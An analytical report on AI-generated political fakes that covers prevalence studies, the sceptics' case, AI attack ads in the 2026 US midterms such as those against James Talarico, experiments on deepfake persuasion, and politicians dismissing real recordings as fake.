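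AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts collected on X, but six months later Livernoche and colleagues found that they had received only 0.52 per cent of the views. The average AI image therefore got about a sixteenth as many views as the average non-AI image. Politically harmful AI images got 0.12 per cent of the views, or about one in 830.

This does not establish that X's ranking held the fakes back, because the accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had small followings and might have had small audiences in a chronological feed too. Moderation doesn't explain the small audiences, since 13.8 per cent of the AI posts and 13.0 per cent of the others had disappeared after six months. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Politics*, found a similar concentration in the 2024 US election, when a tenth of the users who shared AI images on X accounted for 80 per cent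 of those images.

Realistic fabrications that could pass for news photographs were a worrying exception. They were less common but drew more views than most other political categories. An average that includes memes and logo edits is a poor guide to the danger from one convincing picture.

### Counts that start from known fakes

Other researchers start from lists of fakes that journalists or fact-checkers have already noticed. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Four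 of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams, leaving 35 attempts at political deception in a year when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the "AI" videos in the database actually featured a hired actor. Cheapfakes were also far more common than deepfakes. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. In one Indian cheapfake, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

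The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* covers 941 false claims from the 2024 United States campaign. AI played a part in 6 per cent of them. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to state a falsehood without any evidence.

That 6 per cent and the similar Canadian figure measure different things. The Canadian researchers divided AI images by all images, true or false, while the American group divided AI falsehoods by all the falsehoods it had logged.

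| Count | Out of | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 (Livernoche and colleagues) | 187,778 image posts about the election | 5.9% |
| United States, 2024 (News Literacy Project) | 941 false claims | 6% |
| Bangladesh, 2024 (cited by Simon and Altay) | items reviewed by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| India, 2024 (cited by Simon and Altay) | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Meta's platforms, 2024 (cited by Simon and Altay) | misinformation rated by fact-checkers | under 1% |

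The 231 American items that Postiglione and colleagues collected have no such denominator, so they can't show how common fakes were. The researchers used them to study timing, comparing the posting dates with 21 key campaign events. They concluded that fakes cluster around these events, most strongly three or four days beforehand, and they advise platforms and election authorities to be more watchful in the week before a predictable event.

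The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The strongest correlation is only 0.21. Six days in August account for 149 of the 231 items, so the pattern comes largely from one week. When the researchers counted any day within seven days of an event as near it, the 21 events covered all but four days between 20 June and 23 October, so a spike at almost any time would have qualified. They also date the start of the Democratic convention to 21 August, but it opened on the 19th, one day after the biggest spike.

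Another possible cause of the spike is an image generator that would readily draw real politicians, which Musk's AI company, xAI, gave paying X users on 13 August. The spike began the next day. There was no comparable rise before the debates. The dataset contains no fake aimed at a single party's politicians in the week before polling day, when a late release like Slovakia's would be expected.

### Why sceptics think cheaper fakes change little

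For AI fakes to change an election, forgers must produce more misleading material, voters must see it, and it must change what some of them do. Simon and Altay grant the increase in production for the sake of argument and dispute the other two steps.

On persuasion, they argue that people come to an election with party loyalties and social identities, often formed early in life, and that new messages change their views little. In the eight-month advertising experiment described earlier, voters saw an average of 754 political ads each, with little effect. A fake would have to persuade people in one or two viewings, when hundreds of professional ads failed to. The comparison with advertising is weaker, though, for a fake that passes for a leaked recording.

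The argument about attention is stronger. Voters have limited time, and a fake competes for it with entertainment, real news and other political messages. Most people also rely on a few trusted news sources that have reputations to lose. The Canadian view counts fit this argument well, as do American like counts. Fakes posted in the week before the Democratic convention, when supply jumped, averaged about 22,800 likes each, compared with 61,000 for the rest, though a few very popular posts can distort such averages.

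Simon and Altay argue that a larger supply of misleading material matters only if people wanted more than they could already get, and the internet already had plenty. People who share false stories mostly look for ones that fit what they already think, and a miscaptioned photograph works as well for them as a perfect video. Who posts a clip also matters more than its quality, since viewers will trust a blurry phone video from the BBC over a sharp one from a stranger. Kapoor and Narayanan's price estimates support the same conclusion, because a forger who could already buy a fake for a few hundred dollars did not need AI.

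If this is right, AI fakes will largely replace cheapfakes, and the total audience for falsehoods will stay about the same. The sceptics could therefore be right even if AI accounts for a rising share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers record. A rise in the total time people spend on false material would refute them, but none of the counts above measures that.

### What the counts leave out

None of the three fakes in the previous section would have appeared in the Canadian data, because the researchers collected still images from three platforms and had no access to private messages. The Slovak fake was an audio clip played over two photographs, the Irish one was a video, and the Biden one was a phone call. The first two spread on Facebook. Image counts also miss paid attack ads, like those in the 2026 US midterms, and networks of fake accounts, which were an issue in Romania's annulled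 2024 election.

The Indian WhatsApp study is the best answer to the complaint about private messages, because it examined them and found fewer than two dozen AI items among 1,858 viral ones. But it covered only messages that had gone viral, and a fake recording of a mayoral candidate could reach every parents' group in one town without becoming viral by national standards.

The sceptics' premises are also weakest in local races. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to polarised, close contests in which the parties can reach voters about equally well. Simon and Altay accept that AI material could have more effect where few other messages circulate, though they doubt that it would be more effective than an ordinary lie. Price also matters more in local races. Someone trying to swing a presidential election can easily afford $300, but smearing 500 council candidates at that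 price each would cost $150,000. At $10 each it would cost $5,000, and posting in a local Facebook group is free.

The counts are also becoming dated, since most cover 2024 and Canada voted a month before Google released Veo 3. Ahead of the Philippine midterms that same spring, Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* described AI fakes as more frequent, more targeted and more deceptive, while simpler manipulations remained more widespread. Better tools don't give voters more time, so the attention argument still holds. But the claim that a cheapfake works just as well may no longer hold, particularly for a private conversation in a candidate's own voice, which is hard to fake by editing real footage.

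Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the effect would probably have shown up in polling discrepancies. This is a reasonable argument against a shift of five or ten points, but a weak one against a shift of half a point, which ordinary polls cannot detect and which is enough to decide a close race. Simon and Altay do not rule out subtler effects.

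## AI attack ads in the 2026 US midterms

By 11 October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on running ads made with AI, according to *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising. The midterms, held halfway through a president's term, fill the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most governorships. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the money went on 220 ads, and that the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

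The group's count of 220 includes any ad made partly with AI, so not all of them are deepfakes. Some sponsors only used AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. But the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively against opponents, often by showing them doing or saying something embarrassing.

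### How the researchers found the ads

The Canadian researchers ran a detector over every image they could collect, while the Wesleyan group relied on people. The group searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, used news reports and findings from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads, and checked any other ads its coders flagged as looking AI-made. AdImpact also estimated what sponsors paid to run each ad on broadcast television, internet-connected televisions and websites.

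The group published its first count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a second in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026):

| Date of the count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
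| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | over 70% |

The group's coders had only just started in May, so more thorough searching explains some of the growth between May and September, but it can't explain most of it. Twenty of the 33 ads in the first count had appeared since the beginning of April, and spending rose by another $57 million in the five weeks after 4 September, when the coders were well into their work.

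The researchers say all three figures are undercounts. The counts include obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. They leave out AI-generated video that looks like ordinary film, and probably a lot of local material. In February the Republican committee of one Virginia county released three AI ads against the state's Democratic governor, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

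AI ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find, so the true share without one is probably higher than 70 per cent. The party split could be off in either direction. For example, the Republican share would be too high if reporters wrote more about Republican deepfakes than about Democrats' AI stock footage.

The 2024 figure must be too low as well. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* that AI labels were missing from the data it could download, so its staff had to scroll through the political ads on Meta's and Google's sites looking for a small grey line of text. They found 71 examples of AI use of all kinds. But the 2024 count would have had to miss more than 99.9 per cent of that year's spending for the two years to be equal.

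*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total had risen to $187 million after the election, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Deck, summarising an article published by the Poynter Institute, also gives the Republican share of the ads as 90 per cent. This seems inconsistent with the 81 per cent recorded in October, because sponsors would have had to release about 200 more AI ads in three weeks, all of them Republican, to raise the share that far. The 90 per cent probably refers to spending, since Republicans already accounted for 88 per cent of it on 11 October.

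Ad spending for the whole election cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3 per cent of it.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republicans had a much smaller lead in advertising overall. In the two weeks to 11 October, sponsors spent $267 million supporting Republican Senate candidates and $196 million supporting Democratic ones, a Republican share of 58 per cent.

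Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans are more favourable towards the technology. Campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react, and Republican voters have heard their leaders praise AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington research group, called the Trump administration's own use of AI pictures "a really normalizing force" in an interview for *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). The center had reported in November 2025 that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public.

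Democrats used AI too, and accounted for 11 per cent of the AI ads and 14 per cent of the spending on them in September. Candidates of both parties ran AI ads in the Texas primaries.

### The AI versions of James Talarico

The Texas Senate race between Democrat James Talarico and Republican Ken Paxton produced the best-known examples. Talarico was a 37-year-old state representative and former teacher who had studied at a seminary and often quoted the Bible. Paxton, the state's attorney general, had beaten the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in a run-off in May.

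In March the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-generated video of Talarico reading aloud from his old posts on X. He had written the posts but never read them on camera.

In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads over several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things", from *The Sound of Music*, about giving hormones to girls and changing children's gender. Another shows him as a dishevelled street preacher holding a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". In a third, he rolls out a mat at a border fence that says everybody is welcome, while men with tattoos and guns cheer.

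Tuquero traced the material behind these ads. Talarico did say the border should have a giant welcome mat, but he added "and a lock on the door". He also said in a 2023 interview that he loved the trans children who had come to the state capitol the day before to speak up for themselves. But he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, so the song's main accusation is false.

Paxton's own campaign ad followed in September. In it, an AI-generated Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and recites a new version of Genesis: "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." In this version, God then creates six genders. Talarico never defaced a Bible or gave this speech, but in 2021, during debates about transgender athletes, he did tell fellow legislators that God is non-binary and that science recognises six biological sexes. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad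 Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that the ad repeated several of Talarico's real statements about religion and gender identity, some without their context.

Texas law did not require Paxton to disclose the use of AI. A bill to require this passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, but that period began on 4 October, and the ad was out by mid-September. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions a disclosure on one of the other ads described below but none on Paxton's.

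Talarico responded to the ad by telling NBC that he had tried in the legislature to ban deepfakes in campaigns. He said of the people behind the ad, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." In June, his campaign had similarly accused Paxton and Washington interests of distorting his likeness because they could not win on the facts. Neither response addressed the statements he had actually made.

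Nobody has published a figure for how many Texans saw the Bible ad. Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, apart from about $800,000 it shared with the Republican Party, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). So the ad probably reached more people through X and news reports than through paid slots. Citizens for Sanity paid a six-figure sum for the June ads, which appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. That count includes repeat showings, so fewer people saw the ads there, but the song got millions of views online. The group's spending was a small fraction of the nearly $300 million that all sides spent on ads in the race between 8 September and 25 October.

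Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988, according to Cobler (2026) in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. On election night, with counting still under way, Radcliffe (2026) reported in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* that he had 60 per cent of the vote.

### Ossoff, El-Sayed and the line between satire and deception

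In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of AI videos of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, having beauty treatments. The fund is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate its ads with a candidate. The message was that Ossoff "talks pretty" but has an ugly record, a reference to press reports about his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. The ads carried no AI disclosure, and Georgia law did not require one. Ossoff said the ad should come down and called such videos a slippery slope towards "the destruction of truth in political debate".

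In Michigan, the super PAC Front Line Action ran an ad attacking Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. It showed a fake family photograph of El-Sayed with the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another scene, El-Sayed, his half-sister and Piker play a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad carried written and spoken notices that it was made with AI "in whole or in part". The group said El-Sayed's public statements and documented facts about his associates justified the ad.

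The Michigan ad seems much more misleading than the Georgia ad, even though it disclosed its use of AI and the Georgia ad did not. Someone who thinks the Ossoff video is real footage would falsely believe that he had a facial on camera, which hardly matters, and would also learn a reported fact about his spending. Someone who sees the El-Sayed photograph would get a false idea of whom he associates with. The notice doesn't correct this, because "in whole or in part" leaves viewers to work out which part was made with AI. The board game is obviously invented, so a reasonable person could conclude that the notice refers to the game and that the photograph is genuine.

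Other ads are obviously AI-made. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released one in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to pay children in Kathy Hochul's New York. His campaign introduced another with the words "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like". In a Pennsylvania ad, an AI version of the governor, Josh Shapiro, says that the ad is AI-made, thanks data centres for it, and then says he fast-tracked data centres after their backers gave him $5 million. Viewers can't mistake that speech for a real one, but they will still take the $5 million as a factual claim.

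Satire can deceive even viewers who know a scene is fake. They expect parody to exaggerate something true, so they may still believe the accusation behind it. Few viewers would think Talarico put on a dress and sang about hormones, but many could conclude from the song that he wants children to change gender. The welcome-mat ad works like a cheapfake. Its makers left out the lock on the door, much as an Indian editor cut the word "not" from Rahul Gandhi's speech.

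Some fake scenes in attack ads add no accusation, so fact-checkers have no claim to rate. In Kentucky's sixth congressional district, a super PAC called No Going Back ran an ad with several deepfakes of the Democratic candidate, Zach Dembo, including one in which he just stares into the camera. Dembo said he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance.

### Whether fake scandal videos damage a politician

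Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,085 participants on the effects of fakes that falsely linked an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Some participants got the false story as a deepfake or cheapfake video, and others only as text. The experiment used several scandals because a result from a single clip might depend on that clip.

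The videos substantially worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and weakened their intention to vote for him or her, but the text did not. Deepfakes did no more harm than cheapfakes, which supports the sceptics' view that a forger with ordinary editing software could already do most of what a forger with AI can do now.

Some participants also saw a journalistic fact-check, which greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. In the research that Simon and Altay rely on, corrections change beliefs but barely change feelings or votes. The results may differ because much of that research corrected false statements that politicians had made themselves. A supporter has little reason to switch sides after learning that a candidate got a number wrong, whereas a voter who disliked a candidate for taking a bribe loses the whole reason for that dislike after learning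 that the candidate never took it.

Outside a laboratory, the correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake, which was hard in Slovakia. The 2026 ads are also harder to correct than a false claim that a politician took a bribe, because a fact-checker cannot say that Talarico never called God non-binary. Gore's check of the Paxton ad has to explain what the candidate did say, and it takes about ten minutes to read.

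### Whether deepfakes are more believable than other fakes

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether the format of a false story affects how many people believe it, using a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. In one experiment, people scrolled through a news feed that might contain a false scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Up to half of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but about as many believed the headline or the audio.

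In a second experiment, participants had to distinguish real clips of politicians from deepfakes. Partisanship did not affect how well they spotted the deepfakes, but they were much more willing to call a real clip fake if it embarrassed their own side. This suggests that people dismissing real recordings is as much of a danger as people believing fake ones.

Dan found that video hurt a politician and text did not, whereas Barari, Lucas and Munger found no advantage for video, either in how many people believed the scandal or in how they felt about Warren. The choice of Warren may be part of the explanation, because she had run for president that year and a single clip in any format was unlikely to change Americans' firm opinions of her. Barari, Lucas and Munger also used software from 2020, which made deepfakes that are easier to spot than those a campaign would have released in 2026, so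 their experiment may understate the effect of a current video.

Utah Valley University tested newer deepfakes in June 2026 using an invented ballot measure, as described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). The 632 participants said how they would vote on the measure, watched one of four videos (a real or deepfake speaker, for or against it), and then said again how they would vote. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the real and fake videos in how much opinions changed. Almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real, while only half of those who saw a real video did. The most confident participants were three times as likely to get it wrong.

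"No significant difference" is a weaker claim than the headline that deepfakes sway opinion just as effectively. If the researchers split the participants evenly, about 316 people saw a real video and 316 saw a fake. If a quarter of those who saw a real video changed their answer, a study of this size would reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was about ten percentage points or more. Everyone watched a video, so the study also couldn't measure how many people would change their answer simply because they were asked twice.

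The measure was also fictional, so nobody had an opinion about it beforehand. That makes the experiment a better guide to an obscure local referendum than to a Senate race. The experiment tested whether deepfakes could argue a case as well as a real speaker, and apparently they could. Citizens for Sanity was instead trying to make people dislike a man many of them already knew.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
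|---|---|---|
| Dan | 2,085 | Fake scandal videos hurt the politician, text did not, and a fact-check undid most or all of the harm |
| Barari, Lucas and Munger | 5,750 | Up to half believed a deepfake scandal, about as many as believed the same story in text or audio |
| Utah Valley University | 632 | No detectable difference in persuasion between real and fake speakers |

None of the three experiments resembles the experience of a Texan who knew the crayon ad was AI and may have seen it ten times. When the fakes in the first two experiments worked, they did so because people thought the scandal was real. Ridout thinks that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still absorb its false claims, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

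### Whether AI ads backfire

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the real 2026 ads. Campaigns and super PACs may well have run private tests, since they routinely try ads on online panels before buying airtime.

The closest published study tested ads for ordinary brands. Researchers at Syracuse University and the polling company Ipsos showed 3,000 American consumers ten ads made by people and ten AI ads based on the same briefs. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that the AI ads scored about 14 per cent lower on short-term effectiveness and 17 per cent lower on long-term brand strength. Only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence, so most of the gap can't come from hostility to AI. The AI ads were less entertaining and less distinctive. They did best when the message was direct and worst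 when they had to tell a story.

If that holds for politics, AI is a poor way to save money on a big campaign. Suppose a group spends $1 million on airtime, and AI cuts the cost of making the ad from $50,000 to nothing. The group saves about 5 per cent of its budget and gets an ad that is 14 per cent weaker. The calculation is different for a county committee with no money for airtime, or for an ad that shows something no camera could film. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods used to need a full film studio. That exaggerates what a fake recording required, since Kapoor and Narayanan found one would have cost a few hundred dollars without AI, but it is about right for a fake video of a Senate candidate singing in an Alpine dress.

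An attack ad can be less effective without backfiring. It backfires when it makes viewers like the target more, or the attacker less, than if they had seen nothing. The Ipsos study couldn't test this, because none of its brands attacked a rival. Most participants said that learning an ad was AI-made did not change their opinion of the brand, which is mild evidence against a strong backlash. But 79 per cent wanted companies to disclose AI use, and people may be less forgiving when a politician fakes an opponent's words.

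Talarico's campaign tried to make the ads backfire by turning each one into a story about his opponents' honesty. Whether this worked is unknown, but the effort also kept the crayon and the Bible in the news.

### What the election result can and can't tell

After the election, NPR concluded that AI ads had not swayed voters. The results appear to support this. The party behind most of the ads lost badly enough for Talarico to speak of a Democratic sweep (ABC News, *Texas Democrat James Talarico speaks out after projected win against Paxton*, 2026), and the candidate mocked most with AI won a seat his party had not held for decades.

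But this is weak evidence, because Talarico could have won even if the ads had worked. If the AI ads had reduced his share of the vote by two points, he would have won 60 to 40 instead of 62 to 38, and the ads would still have appeared to fail. The result shows only that the ads did not change enough votes for Paxton to win.

Radcliffe's account of the race stresses Paxton's other problems, namely his scandals, which put off moderate and college-educated Republicans, and Talarico's appeal to churchgoing voters whom Democrats rarely reach. A national swing against the Republicans also affected every race, including those without AI ads. Sponsors also chose where to run AI ads. If they used deepfakes mainly in expensive races they were starting to lose, the ads would be associated with Republican losses even if every ad helped a little.

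Paxton's defeat is no more evidence against AI ads than against the other ads that Republicans bought. In the four weeks to 25 October, his side accounted for about 70 per cent of the ad spending in the Texas race, and most of that spending had nothing to do with AI. His defeat does not show that television advertising lowers a candidate's vote. Similarly, *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) found that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump ran almost the same volume of television ads in the 2024 presidential race, and Harris's loss does not show whether her ads gained her votes.

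The better reason to expect a small effect is that political advertising generally has little effect. AI ads accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending, and many ran in Senate races where voters were already seeing dozens of other ads. They would have to be far more persuasive than normal ads to change a result noticeably. Dan's evidence suggests that fake scandal videos might be that persuasive if people believe them, but most of the Talarico ads were not meant to be taken as real.

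Researchers could do better than guess at the ads' effects from the totals, because exposure to a television ad is much easier to trace than exposure to a clip shared on Facebook. Stations broadcast to fixed areas, so an ad can run heavily in one county and not at all in the county next to it. Political scientists have used these boundaries for years to measure the effects of ordinary advertising. AdImpact estimates the spending on each of these ads, and the counties' votes are public, so a similar study for 2026 should be possible. It would not cover ads that ran only online, such as the song, and because so little of the total spending went to AI ads, it would need a market where one of them ran heavily.

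## Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier for politicians to claim that a real recording is fake. On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris held a rally in and around a hangar at Detroit's main airport, and a member of her staff photographed the crowd. Four days later Donald Trump wrote that Harris had "A.I.'d" the picture and that the people in it did not exist.

Donald Trump was repeating a rumour when he claimed that Kamala Harris was using AI to fake her crowd size. Poynter traced it to a post on the afternoon of 10 August by Jake Shields, a martial arts fighter with 735,000 followers on X. The conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza spread it just after six that evening. Trump posted the claim twice the next day, a minute apart, on his own network, Truth Social, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

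The claim was easy to check because thousands of people had been there. Local reporters put the crowd at 15,000, and photographers from Reuters and Getty Images took similar pictures, according to CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit*. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the photograph through two computer models and found no sign of AI or editing, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2024). Software alone would have been weak evidence, since detectors miss many fakes, but the other photographs confirmed that the crowd was real.

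No pollster appears to have asked how many people believed Trump's claim that Harris had faked a crowd of 15,000. The closest is a YouGov poll of 5,850 adults that month, reported by the Miami Herald, in which 38 per cent said Trump usually drew bigger crowds and 32 per cent said Harris did. Someone could easily think Trump drew bigger crowds without believing his claim.

Trump was trying to discredit a rival's evidence of popularity, not to escape a scandal of his own. A year later he blamed AI for a video that spread on 1 September 2025, which showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window of the White House. Smith (2025) reported that Trump had made no public appearance for nearly a week and that rumours about his health were circulating. The White House press office told reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance. Hours later Trump said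 the video had "got to be fake", saying that the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each.

Farid found that the shadows, including the bag's, were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally, according to Newsday (2025). Trump may still have believed what he said. In 2015 Michelle Obama complained that the White House windows didn't open. Reporters usually can't tell whether a false claim of fakery is a lie or an honest mistake. But Trump also described the tactic aloud, saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

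### How a false denial could pay

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* for the benefit liars gain when people know that evidence can be faked. Political scientists distinguish two ways a politician could gain this benefit, one of which is to make people unsure of the evidence. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, responded to a critical Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". He could say this without showing that anyone had forged the report. Voters who decide they cannot know the truth may then not hold the scandal against the politician.

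In October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the riots, but he did not say which ones, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He may well have been right that fakes were circulating, but nobody can check a claim about unspecified images, and it casts doubt on genuine footage too.

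The other way is to tell supporters that an enemy is behind the story. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said in 2017 that tapes of him insulting women and Black people were phony, and that his opponents had released them to disrupt a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts had confirmed that the tapes were real. This kind of claim gives supporters who want to keep backing a politician a reason to do so, and lets them be angry at the other side instead of at him, even if they aren't sure that the tape is fake.

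### The experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, American Political Science Review) tested both tactics in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real scandals in which two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office by then, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, gender or identity.

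In four of the experiments, each participant read about one scandal or, in some cases, watched a clip of it about ten seconds long. About a third, chosen at random, then saw no response from the politician. The rest saw a false denial written by the researchers, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score. At the end, the researchers told everyone the truth.

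| Type of denial | Gain in support after a written report | Gain in support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | 0.17 standard deviations | None detected in 2021 or 2022 |
| Blaming opponents | 0.21 standard deviations | None detected in 2021, 0.14 standard deviations in 2022 |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a middle-ranked participant past about 8 per cent of the others. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either denial, 32 to 34 per cent said this.

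That is a big change for one short statement, given that the average campaign ad or leaflet changes hardly any votes. But the experiment's conditions favored the liar. The denial came seconds after the scandal, no journalist challenged it, and few participants are likely to have had strong feelings about retired politicians. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller outside a survey. In their second experiment, a fact-check of the denial eliminated the gain, but that gain was only 0.08.

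The third experiment leaves it unclear whether politicians benefit from claiming misinformation in particular or from any denial. All 2,996 participants read a written report about a politician, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a claim of misinformation. Compared with the apology, the claim of misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.10 standard deviations and the plain denial raised it by 0.05. The difference between the two denials could be due to chance. Plain denials may therefore work about as well as claims of misinformation, in which case politicians could benefit from false denials long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better now because voters know how much false material is in circulation. Testing this would require a comparable experiment from before false material became a problem.

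The results also fit the two proposed explanations only loosely. If blaming opponents works by rallying supporters, it should do little for members of the other party, but it raised support among them by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 in the politician's own party. The denials also did not reliably make people doubt the scandal. Three experiments found no clear change in belief. The fifth asked more directly whether the politician had made the remark, and 44 per cent said yes without a denial, compared with 35 or 36 per cent after one. Perhaps the denials also work because some voters like a politician who fights back.

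### Why denial worked less well against video

Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to deny than a written report, because people tend to trust what looks and sounds like direct experience. A viewer hears the politician say the words and doesn't have to trust a reporter's account.

The wording of the denials may also have mattered. Politicians accused in writing said the story was false, while those caught on video had to say that somebody had made a deepfake of them. That accusation is more elaborate, and it was less familiar in 2021. More than a fifth of participants in the first experiment had never heard of software that fakes video.

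A cautious reading of the first experiment is that denial gained less against video than against text, and perhaps nothing. With only about 420 people in each video group, the experiment could reliably detect a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations but could easily miss one half that size, so it does not rule out a small gain from denying a video. The difference between text and video was itself only just statistically significant.

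If viewers do trust video this much, they may also disbelieve innocent politicians who call a fake video fake. Michal Šimečka faced this problem in Slovakia, although the fake was an audio recording, which these experiments did not cover. The liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing real recordings as fake, seems most likely to survive with audio, because a secretly recorded conversation usually has one source and no pictures to check.

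### Whether video still protects the truth

By November 2022, only 8 per cent of participants had not heard of deepfakes, and blaming opponents had begun to work as a response to video. Greater awareness of fakes is one possible explanation, but that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year*, published in May 2024, the three researchers still described deepfake claims against video as "currently less believable".

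Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since realistic AI video became common. The newer evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that people trust video less than they used to. Viewers in the Utah Valley University experiment trusted real videos no more than deepfakes, and participants in the Canadian study often mistook real images for fakes. Asking people whether something is real may make them suspicious, but so may a politician's claim that a recording is a deepfake.

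Surveys show a lot of general doubt about AI-generated content. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, found that only 20 per cent of Americans think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims Across Seven Months of Surveys* reported that in August 2025, 35 per cent of Americans believed AI-made pictures and videos of Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls were real, and another 38 per cent were unsure. That survey asked about fakes, so it does not show whether the same people would have doubted a real video as readily.

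People can also reject well-recorded events even when AI is not involved. In a poll that Michigan Public (2026) reported in May, 30 per cent of Americans thought that at least one of the three attempts on Trump's life was staged. In Barari, Lucas and Munger's experiment, party loyalty made people more likely to dismiss real clips.

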